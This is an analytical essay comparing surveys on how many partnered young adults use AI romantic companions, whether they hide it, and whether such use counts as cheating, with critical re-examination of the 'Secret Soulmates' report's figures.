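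The remaining differences should affect Gallup's figure in opposite ways. Gallup counted anyone who had done this even once in the past month, which should make its figure higher than a count of people who answered "often". But it left out people who had used a companion heavily and then stopped, which should make its figure lower. Willoughby and colleagues describe the Gallup result as use "at least once a month", which isn't quite right, because someone who did this once in the past month may never have done it before or since.

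The 10% may be a little high too. EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* reports that 74% of the sample had used a chatbot in the past month, but doesn't make clear whether the 10% is a share of everyone or only of those users. If it is a share of users only, the figure for the whole age group is 7.4%.

### The main surveys

Pew Research Center has the best sample. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 members of Pew's randomly recruited panel. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the results by age.

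Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center used YouGov's opt-in panel in May 2026, but with more statistical correction than quotas provide. YouGov matched respondents on gender, age, race and education to a sample drawn from a large government survey, then weighted the results, partly by how people voted in 2024.

Verasight, a polling company, recruits some panelists through random samples of addresses and random text messages, and others through online targeting. Verasight asked about feelings in *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025) and about apps in *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a much larger Gallup survey of teenagers and young adults. The last row of the table shows the *Secret Soulmates* team's earlier survey.

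| Survey | Population | Behaviour | Period and frequency | Recruitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willoughby and colleagues, 2026 report | Partnered US adults, 18–30 | Chatting with an AI that acts like a committed partner | "Often", at any time | Opt-in, with quotas | 15% |
| Gallup, October 2025 | US adults, 18–28 | Using AI as a girlfriend or boyfriend | At least once in the past month | Not given in the coverage | 10% |
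| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults under 30 | Using chatbots for companionship | "Ever use", no minimum | Random | 7% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | US adults who use the internet | Romantic chat | At least once in the past six months | Opt-in, matched and weighted | 2.4% |
| Verasight, November 2025 | US adults | Feeling an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot | Ever | Part random, part online | 6% |
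| Verasight, May 2026 | US adults | Using AI companion apps | Ever; "frequent user" | Part random, part online | 35%; 8% |
| Gallup, reported November 2026 | Ages 15–22, in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | No period given | Online | 33% |
| Wheatley Institute, 2025 report | US adults | Chatting with an AI that simulates a romantic partner | Ever | Online, with quotas | 19% |

YouGov found that 27% of adult internet users had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, which ranged from entertainment to romantic chat. Of those users, 9% had used one for romantic chat, which is 2.4% of all adult internet users (9% of 27%).

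The rate for young adults is higher, though the Imagining the Digital Future Center doesn't publish it directly. Among internet users aged 18 to 29, 36% had used AI for at least one of the seven purposes. Among people under 45 who had done so, 10% reported romantic chat. If that 10% also holds for the under-30s, about 3.6% of internet users aged 18 to 29 had chatted romantically with an AI in the past six months. This estimate is rough because only about 90 people of all ages in the survey reported romantic chat. If the rate among under-30s who had used AI for these purposes were 20% instead of 10%, the estimate would be about 7%.

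### Surveys about companions in general

The two largest figures in the table, 35% and 33%, say little about romance.

Verasight's 35% seems too high even as the share of people who have ever tried a companion app. *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), which reports on the same day's polling, found that 40% of Americans said they had never interacted with an AI chatbot. If both figures were right, nearly six in ten people who have used any chatbot would have used a companion app. Yet only 8% of the people in the Elon survey, all of whom used AI for social or personal purposes, had used Character.AI in the past six months. Many of the Verasight respondents who reported using a companion app were probably thinking of ChatGPT.

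Gallup's 33% comes from more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, so it includes minors, and the question was not limited to romance. The figure probably also overstates American use. Gault reports that young people in the United States, Canada and Britain were the least interested in AI, with only 20% using it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

Verasight's question about feelings is more useful because it mentioned romance and wasn't limited to a particular period. Only 6.4% of adults said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. This figure could miss some users of AI romantic companions, since a person can role-play with a chatbot and feel nothing for it. But it also includes people who felt attached to a chatbot as a friend or adviser.

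### Where the 28% came from

A much higher figure, 28%, often appears in discussions of AI romance. It comes from *Artificial Romance*, a poll by Vantage Point, a counselling practice in Texas, though some coverage has wrongly credited it to the Institute for Family Studies.

The most likely source of the confusion is *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’* (2025), a short item on the Institute for Family Studies' website. It reproduces the opening of a story from The Independent but stops just before the sentence that names Vantage Point. A reader who saw only this page could easily assume that the institute had done the survey. This is an inference from the two texts, and nobody appears to have confirmed it.

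Vantage Point polled 1,012 US adults through SurveyMonkey, and 28% said they had at least one "intimate or romantic" relationship with an AI. The category ranged from a committed relationship to a casual sexy chat. One respondent reported sexual chats but added that they weren't a relationship. People claimed some kind of relationship, romantic or not, with systems including Alexa, GitHub's coding assistant and Grammarly.

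Even with such a broad definition, 28% of all adults is hard to believe. Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI* reports a poll in which only 15% of men and 8% of women said they had flirted with AI, which is much milder.

Vantage Point also claims that people in successful relationships are more likely to pursue romance with an AI. Its evidence is that up to 53% of the people with an AI romance also had a committed human relationship. But many American adults have a partner, so a random group of AI users might well show a similar share. To support the claim, Vantage Point would have to compare the rates of AI romance among people with and without partners, and it doesn't publish those rates.

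The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* reports that, in an earlier YouGov poll, fewer than 1% of young adults who were neither married nor living with a partner already had an AI romantic partner. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots?* gives the sample as 2,000 adults under 40. This result doesn't refute the 15%, because "having" an AI partner is a much stronger claim than having chatted with one. It does suggest that few people would say they have an AI partner, at least among those without a spouse or live-in partner.

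### The same team's 2025 survey

The nearest thing to a baseline for *Secret Soulmates* is the same team's earlier survey of 2,969 US adults. The first results appeared in the Wheatley Institute's *Counterfeit Connections*, followed by a journal article, *Artificial connections* (Willoughby, Dover and colleagues, 2025).

The Wheatley Institute's main result was that 19% of adults had ever chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner. That is probably too high for the country as a whole, even if everyone answered truthfully, because the researchers recruited an extra 1,000 people aged 18 to 30, and young adults were about twice as likely as older ones to say yes. The rates were 31% for young men and 23% for young women, compared with 15% for older men and 10% for older women. Those rates average 19% only if young adults made up about 45% of the sample. Young adults are roughly a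 fifth of American adults, which would put the average between 15% and 16%. The researchers did not publish this calculation, which assumes equal numbers of men and women in each age group.

The figures for young adults don't have this problem, and a survey by Match.com and the Kinsey Institute gives them some support. In that survey, 33% of Gen Z respondents had interacted with AI as a romantic companion, according to Gizmodo.

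*Artificial connections* also reports that people in committed relationships and religious people had higher odds of chatting romantically with an AI and of seeking out AI-generated pornography. In Dolan's view, the result for committed people challenges the assumption that loneliness drives most AI romance. *Simulated Soulmates*, the Institute for Family Studies article about the new survey, goes further and suggests that people with partners may be "just as likely, if not more likely" to use AI companions.

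If that's right, surveys of all young adults understate use among those with partners. But the result for religious people is odd enough to suggest that some respondents may have said yes to everything. Such people would claim a partner, a religion, an AI girlfriend and an interest in AI pornography, and a few dozen of them could link all four in the data. The finding may be real, but researchers need to replicate it in another survey with a random sample.

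In the first survey, about 27% of young adults had ever chatted with an AI romantic companion. In the second, a year or so later, as many as 49% of young adults with partners had done so. This difference may not mean that use nearly doubled, because the second figure covers only people with partners.

The two surveys differ in almost every way that matters to the comparison. The later survey left out single people, who had lower odds of use in the 2025 survey. The 2025 question was about companion apps that simulate a romantic partner, while many people in the later survey counted ChatGPT. In 2025 people answered yes or no, but in the later survey three of the four points on the scale counted as at least some use, so someone who answered at random would be counted as a user 75% of the time instead of 50%.

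The earlier results include no figure comparable to the 15%, because they count anyone who had ever tried a companion. Use of AI companions may well have grown since then. Rogelberg cites Pew data in which the share of adults under 30 who had ever used any chatbot rose from 55% in 2024 to 66% in 2026, but those figures cover all chatbot use and can't show how much romantic use grew.

### Why Pew's figure is less than half as high

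Pew's 7% comes from the strongest sample, so its gap with the 15% needs explaining. One possibility is that people who flirt or role-play with a chatbot don't think of it as "companionship". Pew also asked about using chatbots for fun or entertainment, and 33% of adults under 30 said they did. Someone who has explicit conversations with a chatbot for the thrill might report using it for entertainment but not for companionship.

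This explanation works less well for the 15%, which comes from a question about chatting with an AI that acts like a *committed* partner. Most people who often talk to one would presumably accept that it keeps them company. The explanation would be a good one if the 15% were a count of people who role-play.

The Elon survey partly tests whether a difference in vocabulary explains the gap, because respondents could tick romantic chat and companionship "when they feel lonely" as separate purposes. Among people under 45 who used AI for at least one of the survey's seven purposes, 24% ticked the item about loneliness. If the same rate applies to the 36% of internet users aged 18 to 29 who had such a use, then 8.6% of young internet users had used AI for companionship when lonely, close to Pew's 7%. Romantic chat adds 3.6% at most. Even if nobody ticked both, only about 12% had used AI for either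 purpose, and once in six months was enough to count. Some respondents may have counted sexual role-play as "entertainment", but a difference in vocabulary probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

The other possibility is that 15% is too high because of who answered. If the true share were 7%, the formula from the discussion of insincere respondents shows that about 9% of the sample would have to be insincere and all choose "often" to produce 15%. The insincere share would have to be 19% if only half of them chose "often", and 44% if they ticked at random, so random ticking is not a credible explanation. A smaller group who say yes to almost everything is more plausible, since Pew's test found such people among young opt-in respondents.

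However, opt-in recruitment can't fully explain the differences, because YouGov's panel is also opt-in and produced the lowest romantic figure in the table. The question format may also have contributed. A careless respondent can skip most of a list that says "select all that apply", but has to choose a point on a four-point scale.

The difference between men and women is another small hint that the *Secret Soulmates* data contain some noise. In the Elon survey, about 3.3% of men and 1.4% of women who use the internet had chatted romantically with an AI, a ratio of more than two to one. (These percentages combine the Imagining the Digital Future Center's rates for each sex.) In *Secret Soulmates*, the ratio for regular chatting was less than 1.4 to one. False answers spread evenly over both sexes would shrink the ratio in this way. But the Elon figures cover adults of all ages, and young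 women with partners may be more interested in AI companions than older women are.

Part of the gap could also be real, because Pew's 7% includes single people. Suppose half of adults under 30 have a partner, and people with partners are twice as likely as single people to use chatbots for companionship. Then the rate would be 9.3% among people with partners and 4.7% among single people. Even if no single person used a chatbot this way, the rate among people with partners would be 14%, still short of the 15% who told Willoughby and colleagues that they do it often.

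The gap between 7% and 15% most likely has several causes. Some people in Pew's survey probably didn't count romantic or sexual chat as companionship, and people with partners may use AI companions somewhat more than single people do. Neither effect seems large enough to explain the gap unless the opt-in sample also overstates use somewhat.

### The range that remains

Three surveys covered similar enough ages and behaviour to compare with the 15%. Their figures for use among all young adults are about 4% (Elon, by the estimate above), 7% (Pew) and 10% (Gallup). Verasight asked about feelings, and its 6.4% covers adults of all ages. In Pew's survey, 7% of under-30s used chatbots for companionship, compared with 4% of all adults (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The same ratio would put Verasight's figure for young adults at about 11%, near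 the top of the range from the other three surveys, but that includes attachments that weren't romantic.

None of these surveys gives a separate figure for young adults with partners. If half of young adults have a partner and are twice as likely as the others to use an AI romantic companion, the range of 4% to 10% becomes roughly 5% to 13% for people with partners. The doubling is a guess, and if single people use companions just as much, the range stays at 4% to 10%. Either way, 15% is above the range, even though the three surveys either counted people who had done this only once or set no minimum frequency. The true share of partnered young adults who *often* chat with an AI romantic companion is therefore probably below 15%, and 5% or 10% would fit the other surveys better.

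## How many hide it, and whether it counts as cheating

Willoughby and colleagues asked regular users how much their human partner knew about their use of an AI companion. Thirty percent said their partner knew nothing about it, 11% said their partner was somewhat aware, and 14% said mostly aware. These add up to 55%, which is the basis for the claim that about half of regular users hide some or all of their use.

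That claim depends on counting the "mostly aware" group. Without it, the figure is 41%, and only 30% have partners who know nothing about the AI companion. A woman whose husband knows about her AI boyfriend but hasn't read their messages could honestly answer "mostly aware". Few people would call that a "double-life", the authors' phrase for what some of these young adults may be living.

### From regular users to the whole sample

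The table converts these percentages into shares of all the partnered young adults in the survey, which the authors don't publish. It has two versions because the authors describe the people who answered as those who often used AI companions "or roleplayed" with them. This could mean the 15% who often chat, or the roughly 19% who often chat, role-play or do both.

| What the partner knows | Share of regular users | Share of whole sample, if 15% are regular users | Share of whole sample, if 19% are |
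|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Somewhat aware | 11% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Mostly aware | 14% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| All three groups | 55% | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| Everything (the remainder) | 45% | 6.8% | 8.6% |

Roughly 8% to 10% of respondents hide something about their regular use, and 4% to 6% hide all of it. Reports that 1 in 7 have a secret AI romance, such as the Deseret News story, are wrong. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Romances Undermine Real-Life Relationships Among Young Adults* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, contains the same error.

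Surveys with better samples suggest that fewer than 15% of partnered young adults are regular users, which would make secrecy less common too. If 5% to 10% are regular users and the same share of them hide something, that would be about 3% to 5.5% of all partnered young adults. None of these figures includes occasional users, who can also keep secrets. Willoughby and colleagues published nothing about what occasional users' partners know.

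### Only one partner answered

The researchers questioned only one member of each couple, so the answers reflect what users believe their partners know. A partner who has glanced at the user's phone may know more than the user thinks. Another may know that the user talks to ChatGPT every night, but not that the conversations are romantic.

Some users also seem to have called their partner "mostly aware" when the partner knew about no more than half of their AI use. Users whose partners were partially aware estimated that the partner knew about 37% of it on average, and only 28% said the partner knew about more than half. Yet the "mostly aware" made up 14 of the 25 percentage points in this group, or 56%, so at least half of them must have meant half or less. Alternatively, the 37% and 28% figures may also include users whose partners knew nothing. The "mostly aware" would then be 14 of 55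 points, or 25%, which is much closer to 28%.

A survey of both partners would settle some of this. *Friends, Lovers or Nothing*, an experiment about sex robots and platonic "love robots", asked people how much they would dislike a partner's use of a robot, and how much they thought their partner would dislike theirs. Asking both members of a couple the same questions about AI companions would show whether users predict their partners' feelings correctly.

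"Secret Soulmates" also concludes that some young men in particular are "retreating into secret digital relationships". Men did report more use than women, but the published secrecy figures aren't broken down by sex, so nobody outside the team can tell whether men hide more of their use.

A Canadian survey suggests that secrecy may be at least as common elsewhere. News Arena's *Does flirting with an AI companion count as cheating?* (2026), republished from The Conversation, describes unpublished research on 1,815 adults. Nearly two-thirds of the AI companion users among them had hidden their use from their partner. The article doesn't specify whether that includes people who told their partner only part of it, so the comparable American figure could be either 55% or 30%.

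### Answers that seem to conflict

Willoughby and colleagues describe users who see little wrong with secrecy and expect their partners not to mind, but still badly want to keep the secret. The authors treat this as a contradiction. Much of it disappears when we match the answers to the people who gave them.

| Answer | Share | Who answered, according to the body of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI companion use secret from a partner is bad | 32% | Regular users |
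| My partner would react positively | 50% | Regular users |
| My partner would be neutral | 16% | Regular users |
| My partner would disapprove of my full use | 52% | Regular users who haven't fully disclosed |
| Disclosure would harm the relationship | 34% | Regular users who haven't fully disclosed |
| It matters that my partner doesn't learn the full extent | 69% | Regular users who are hiding it |
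| Keeping it secret takes little or no effort | 42% | Frequent users |

The 69% figure is the most problematic because it is described in two ways. In the body of the report it covers only people who were hiding their use, but in the summary and in the authors' article for the Institute for Family Studies it covers "users" in general. The narrower version is almost certainly right. Only 55% of regular users had anything left to hide, so 69% of all regular users would have to include many people whose partners already knew everything.

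If the 69% is a share of those hiding something, it comes to about 38% of all regular users, or just under 6% of the whole sample. This is probably the best estimate of how many people have a secret in the ordinary sense, something they don't want their partner to find out. Another 17% of regular users hadn't told their partner everything but didn't think it important that their partner never find out. For some of them, the subject may never have come up.

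Half of all regular users expect a positive reaction, while 52% of those who haven't fully disclosed their use expect disapproval. These figures are compatible because they describe different groups, and many of those who expect a positive reaction may have partners who already know and don't mind. If everyone who had disclosed everything expected a positive reaction, only about one in eleven of the others would have to expect one to bring the total to 50%.

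The table's labels may also be wrong. The shares expecting a positive reaction, a neutral one and harm to the relationship add up to exactly 100%, so they may be one group's answers to a single question. Even then, the figures would conflict little, because the half who didn't expect a positive reaction would nearly match the 52% who expected disapproval.

Wanting to keep a secret is also consistent with thinking secrecy is acceptable. Only 32% of regular users called secrecy bad, and they may mostly be the ones who had told their partners.

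Among people hiding their use, 69% thought it important that their partner not find out, but only 52% expected their partner to disapprove. So at least 17% of this group wanted to keep the secret even though they didn't expect disapproval. They may have been embarrassed, since many people would rather not have a spouse read their sexual fantasies, even if the spouse wouldn't disapprove. They may also have been unsure how their partner would react.

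Willoughby and colleagues instead conclude from the 42% that people hide their use largely because it is easy. Ease explains how someone can keep a secret, but not why they would want to. It was also a minority answer, and if the rest said that hiding took more than a little effort, most of these users were working to hide their use. That fits fear of the partner's reaction better than convenience.

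### How many people call it cheating

The survey's respondents were divided on whether using an AI companion is cheating. Four in ten said it isn't, 28% were neutral and about a third said it is. Asked whether using one while married is acceptable, 37% agreed that it is, 32% were neutral and the remaining 31% or so disagreed. These answers appear to come from the whole sample, and the authors don't report regular users' answers separately.

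Other polls give very different totals, partly because they describe different behaviour. The best comparison comes from YouGov's *How many Britons say they have ever cheated on a partner?*, which covers AI chats alongside 11 other behaviours. Talker Research asked Americans in July 2026 only about flirting. Two surveys covered single people. The radio station Alice 96.5 describes Match's 2025 survey in *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating?*, and VICE describes one by DatingAdvice.com and the Kinsey Institute in *People Are Cheating on Their Partners*. WACO-FM's *Only Half Of Adults Consider An AI Romance Cheating* (2025) gives the results of the poll by Vantage Point, the Texas counselling practice.

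| Source | Who answered | Behaviour | Called it cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talker Research | US adults | Flirting with AI | 24% |
| YouGov | British adults | Romantic or sexual conversations with a chatbot | 30% |
| Willoughby and colleagues | Partnered US adults, 18–30 | Using an AI companion | About 32% |
| Alice 96.5 (Match survey) | US singles | Having an AI boyfriend or girlfriend | 40% |
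| News Arena (Canadian survey) | Canadian adults | A partner's use of an AI romantic companion | About half |
| VICE (Kinsey survey) | Singles | Falling in love with an AI or sexting with one | 61% |
| WACO-FM (Vantage Point poll) | US adults | A romantic or intimate relationship with AI | 66% |

The share who call it cheating generally rises as the behaviour becomes more serious. It also depends on which answers a survey offers. Vantage Point's 66% combines the 49% who called it cheating with the 17% who called it cheating but acceptable. YouGov offered a middle answer, "not harmless" but not cheating, and 41% of Britons chose it. Only 10% said romantic or sexual chats with AI were harmless.

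Many more people therefore disapprove of this than consider it infidelity. YouGov's two critical answers add up to 71%, close to the roughly three-quarters of Canadians who said they would react negatively to a partner's use. Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) reports that two in five singles said they would not date someone who used a companion app, as did 51% of women aged 18 to 24.

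The *Secret Soulmates* respondents look unusually tolerant beside these results, and their youth doesn't explain it. Talker found that 36% of Gen Z considered flirting with AI cheating, compared with 24% of all adults, although Gen Z was also the group most likely to have flirted with AI (27%). Young Canadians also reacted more negatively than older ones. YouGov found no consistent age pattern across the behaviours it listed, but under-30s were stricter than others about flirting and about talking to models on OnlyFans, a site where people pay for sexual content.

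The tolerance may come partly from the number of AI users in the sample. But even if all the regular users found a companion acceptable while married, about 26% of everyone else would have to agree for the total to reach 37%. Some of the gap with YouGov must come from wording, since a person can find something acceptable without thinking it harmless. Respondents who agree with whatever statement they see would also raise the 37%. Still, the comparison is another hint that these respondents are friendlier to AI companions than young adults in general.

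Women are more likely than men to consider AI romance cheating. In Britain, 38% of women and 22% of men called romantic or sexual AI chats cheating, and Canadian women were about twice as likely as Canadian men to call companion use infidelity. Religious and socially conservative Canadians were also more likely to call it that.

### What partners do when they find out

Almost all of this evidence comes from people imagining that a partner has a chatbot. ZipHealth's *Would You Sleep With A Robot?* is one of the few sources with figures on how partners actually reacted, though it is a company's marketing survey and so a weak source. Of people who had engaged romantically with AI, 19% had told a partner who was supportive, 5% had a partner who was uncomfortable, and 5% reported serious conflict.

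If those groups don't overlap, about two-thirds of the reported reactions were supportive. People now hiding their use might not get the same response, since those who expect support are the most likely to speak up. Still, the figure makes it plausible that many regular users in *Secret Soulmates* expect, or have already had, a positive reaction.

Reactions may also depend on what someone thinks of the technology. Szczuka and Krämer found that women with a negative view of robots in general were more upset by the idea of a partner having sex with one, according to *Investigating the differences between females perceive same-gender and heterogender sex robots*.

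### Whether an affair needs a second person

The simplest defence of having an AI companion is that there is nobody to have an affair with. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* describes two philosophers' accounts that support this. Paula Sweeney treats a chatbot as both a piece of technology and a fictional character, and Fintan Mallory argues that people engage with that character in make-believe, without really believing in it. On this view, exchanging love letters with a chatbot is closer to writing a novel than to committing adultery.

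The best reply is that infidelity concerns what the user takes away from the human partner. The article in News Arena defines it as a breach of exclusivity that diverts love, attention or emotional investment from the primary relationship. That can happen even if the companion is not a person. One of the YouTube commenters quoted in *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?* defends AI romance as real "because it invokes feelings within us", but a jealous spouse could use the same point to argue that it is cheating.

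Many people already call some one-sided attachments cheating. In YouGov's poll, 40% said this about developing romantic feelings for another person without acting on them, even though that person may never know. Only 16% said it about sexual fantasies. An AI companion replies, unlike a fantasy, but isn't a person, and the figure for AI companions falls between the two at 30%.

Having a real person on the other end does seem to matter. 47% of Britons considered direct contact with sexual content creators, such as OnlyFans models, to be cheating. But only 26% said the same of flirting, presumably with a human, slightly fewer than for AI chats. The Canadians reacted about as negatively to AI companions as to dating apps and webcamming, which involve other people, and more negatively than to AI pornography or sex toys.

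The institutes' "counterfeit" argument is in tension with the charge of infidelity. If exchanges with a chatbot can never be genuinely relational, as Carroll maintains, they are harder to describe as a second relationship. Both claims can be true only if the betrayal lies in how the user treats the human partner.

### Whether each couple can decide for itself

Couples differ about pornography, flirting and friendships with former partners, so perhaps they should set their own rules for chatbots too. The Canadian survey gives this some support: people in non-monogamous relationships were about half as likely as those in committed monogamous ones to call companion use infidelity. Whether it counts as cheating also depends on what the chatbot is used for. In AARP's *Is a Romantic Relationship With a Chatbot Cheating?*, the psychologist Rachel Needle says that most partners probably won't worry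 if someone uses a chatbot to vent after a stressful day or get relationship advice.

Many couples have probably never discussed whether using an AI companion is cheating. McPherson, in *Do AI Chats Count As Cheating?*, suggests that readers raise the subject with their partners, and a rough calculation supports this advice. If couples formed at random and, as in *Secret Soulmates*, 32% of people thought AI companion use was cheating and 40% thought it wasn't, partners would hold opposite views in about 26% of couples (2 × 0.32 × 0.40). Real couples probably agree more often than random pairs, but many would still disagree without knowing it.

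Unspoken rules arguably count as well. Few couples explicitly agree not to sext other people, but the lack of an explicit rule is no excuse because nearly everyone shares the expectation. Opinion on AI companions is much more divided, so a user can sincerely misjudge what a partner assumes. A user who suspects that the partner would object has less of an excuse.

### Whether the deception is what matters

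Many therapists care more about the deception than about the chatbot. Michael Salas, who owns Vantage Point, told the press that cheating includes "secrecy, deception and breaking agreements". *Is It Cheating If Your Affair Is with AI?*, from Daniel Dashnaw Couples Therapy, says that flirting with AI isn't automatically cheating if the partner knows about it, because "the problem is secrecy." An advantage of this view is that people can judge whether someone has behaved badly without first deciding what a chatbot is.

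But leaving something unsaid isn't always deception. People don't usually owe their partners a full account of their daydreams, which is why the article in News Arena distinguishes privacy from secrecy. Saying that a user *should* have told a partner assumes that the partner had a right to know, which again depends on what the couple expected of each other.

The charge of cheating is most convincing against people who hide their use and expect disapproval, because they can't easily claim they thought their partner wouldn't mind. By Willoughby and colleagues' figures, this group makes up about 29% of regular users (52% of the 55%), or about 4% of all respondents if 15% are regular users.

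A wife who knows all about her husband's AI girlfriend may still hate it, and may never have agreed to it. YouGov asked about romantic or sexual AI conversations in general, without mentioning secrecy, and most respondents still thought they were not harmless.

### Whether a transcript would read like an affair

Willoughby told Deseret News that users go through an "internal rationalization process". He said they don't think they're cheating, but they wouldn't want a partner to read a transcript, because it would "feel and read as if I'm cheating on them". The article for the Institute for Family Studies adds that the excuse "it's only AI" may seem hollow to someone having a deeply personal exchange.

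Dashnaw's practice offers a similar test, which suggests replacing "AI" with "neighbor" or "co-worker" in the story. If the new version would be infidelity, the test counts the original as infidelity too. This is useful against self-deception because it shifts users' attention from the technology to what they have written, including promises, sexual requests and confidences they haven't shared with their partners.

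The test is weaker as proof of infidelity, because it replaces the chatbot with a human being, and the dispute is about whether it matters that no human is there. An erotic novel written in the first person would fail the same test. So might an actor's love scene, if someone read the lines without knowing they came from a script. A message that would be a real invitation if sent to a neighbour may be play when the user sends it to a chatbot.

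That reply works well for someone acting out a story with a series of invented strangers, but badly for someone who sincerely tells one companion every day that they love it. Willoughby's survey doesn't show how many users would dread a partner reading the transcript, since the closest published question was about the partner learning the full extent of their use. Users could also be ashamed of a transcript that was only fantasy, or comfortable with one that would deeply hurt their partner.

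## Why people with partners say they use AI companions

Willoughby and colleagues published figures for two reasons that partnered users gave for having an AI companion: 68% believed it enhanced their real relationships, and 54% used it to replace specific human relationships. The researchers infer that many people turn to AI companions because their human relationships leave needs unmet.

That may be right, but neither question measured it. Someone who tried a companion out of curiosity could later decide it was good for the relationship. The question about replacement didn't mention the partner, so users may have been thinking of a friend, a parent or an ex. The 54% also includes people who said a companion did this only "sometimes".

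The published results include no figures for boredom, curiosity, loneliness or sexual interest, but other research suggests some of these matter. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues had a language model classify the main need behind each Reddit post, romantic companionship came first (23.3% of posts), followed by entertainment (15.1%), curiosity (8.6%) and emotional support (8.4%). Sex accounted for 3.2%. Social media trends also play a part. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 Chinese-speaking people in romances with chatbots, and 21 mentioned the same influencer, who had posted about dating ChatGPT.

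### How a companion can both enhance and replace

If the same users answered both questions, at least 22% of them must have agreed with both, because 68% and 54% add up to 122%. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 37%. (The report gives neither figure.)

One person can hold both views. Vera, the woman from Massachusetts who fell in love with a customised version of Claude, is married. Tait reports that her husband works a lot, that her friends and family live in another country, and that she has struggled to make new friends since moving. She vents to the chatbot about her autoimmune disorder. Tait doesn't describe the effect on her marriage, but someone in Vera's position could reasonably say that the chatbot both replaces the friend she would otherwise call and improves her marriage.

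People can also use a companion for one part of a relationship and keep the rest with their partner. A man who tells a chatbot about his bad day at work instead of telling his wife may have a more cheerful evening with her and believe the chatbot has improved their marriage.

Male users were more likely than female users to say that companions enhance their human relationships (about 76% versus 62%) and that companions replace specific relationships at least sometimes (60% versus 49%). Willoughby and colleagues call men only "slightly more likely" to report enhancement and present replacement as the real difference between the sexes, but their charts don't support this distinction. The gap is 14 percentage points for enhancement and 12 for replacement, and the average scores differ by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale in both cases.

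Women's answers about using AI companions to replace parts of their relationships had two peaks, with 34% choosing "never" and 35% "sometimes". "Secret Soulmates" suggests that one group of women may want to enrich their relationships and another to replace parts of them. But the chart doesn't show how the women who chose "never" answered the question about enhancement. Some of them may have thought a companion neither replaced nor enhanced their relationships, since 38% of female users disagreed that it enhances them.

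### Comparisons with human partners

Users also compared their companions with the people in their lives. The report's summary and body give different results for the same statements, and a chart in the body gives some results by sex.

| Statement | Summary | Body | Men (chart) | Women (chart) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is easier to talk about my feelings with AI than with real people | 68% | 88% | Not given | Not given |
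| I am more open with AI than with real people | 66% | 88% | Not given | Not given |
| It is easier to be myself with AI | 65% | 88% | Not given | Not given |
| I wish my partner behaved more like my AI | 50% | 60% | 63.3% | 52.8% |
| I wish conversations with my partner were more like those with my AI | 56% | 68% | 70.6% | 58.5% |
| I wish my partner looked more like my AI | Not given | Not given | 62.1% | 40.3% |

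The discrepancy may arise because the summary covers everyone who had tried a companion and the body covers only frequent users, though the report does not say so. Its wording fits this explanation for the wishes about partners, which the summary attributes to "users" and the body to "frequent" users, but not for the first three statements, which both passages attribute to people who chat regularly.

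The reported percentages are at least mathematically compatible. According to the body of the report, 15% of the sample often chatted with a companion and another 34% had tried it. If 88% of the first group and 68% of everyone who had ever chatted found AI easier to talk to, then about 59% of the occasional users must have agreed. The same calculation gives 46% for occasional users who wished their partner behaved more like the AI, and both figures are believable.

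The chart is also hard to reconcile with either pair of figures in the text. The summary's 50% and 56% are lower than the chart's rates for both men and women, so no mix of the two sexes could produce them. The body's 60% and 68% would require roughly 70% to 80% of frequent users to be men, but about half were, judging by the survey's rates of regular chatting. With that mix, the chart's rates average 58% for behaviour and 64% for conversations. These are probably better estimates for frequent users than the figures in the text, although "Secret Soulmates" doesn't include them.

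The identical 88% for three separate statements is also a little suspicious. It could be a coincidence, a copying error or a sign that some people agreed with every statement in the list. The Wheatley Institute reported that only 42% of users in the same team's 2025 survey agreed that AI programs are easier to talk to than real people. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 39% of adults who use AI for social or personal purposes think it understands them better than most people do. Both surveys covered adults of all ages and lighter users, so lower figures are expected, but the gap between 42% and 88% is still large.

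Even the correct percentages wouldn't show that users prefer AI to their partners. The first three statements compare AI with "real people", who include colleagues and strangers. The other three are about the partner, but a woman can wish her husband listened as patiently as a chatbot without wanting to replace him with one. None of the published questions was about whether users would choose the AI or their partner.

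The result on appearance is harder to interpret charitably, because partners can't make themselves look like a generated picture, though they can learn to listen better. This result also shows the widest gap between men and women, at 22 points.

### What users say at length

Interviews can show what people get from a companion, but not how common each experience is. Chen and Hiniker interviewed their 16 participants for an average of 66 minutes each. Twelve then joined a diary study and had a week to annotate screenshots of important moments from their past chats, such as the start of the romance or a difficult conversation. They chose what to share, so the researchers saw the relationships largely as the participants wanted to present them.

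Most participants felt the romance had done them good. They felt understood and supported, and some said they had learned skills they could use with people. One woman learned to tell a boyfriend right away when he upset her, instead of saying nothing and losing her temper later.

Participants found it hard to stop. One woman who tried to go a few days without her companion said "It feels like taking drugs", and another participant skipped classes to chat. Seven of the 16 had broken up with a companion, and five of them went back. Some had also lost interest in human romance. One said she could probably accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family, since she had already experienced an ideal relationship with her AI.

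Two women in Chen and Hiniker's study, which wasn't specifically about people with partners, described how a companion fitted in with a human boyfriend. One had turned to AI when her boyfriend wanted to break up with her. She later said the chatbot had taught her to pause before acting on her anger, but that so much one-sided validation had left her less able to comfort other people. The second said that talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. She called him "probably the biggest victim of that", but didn't think it was a big problem.

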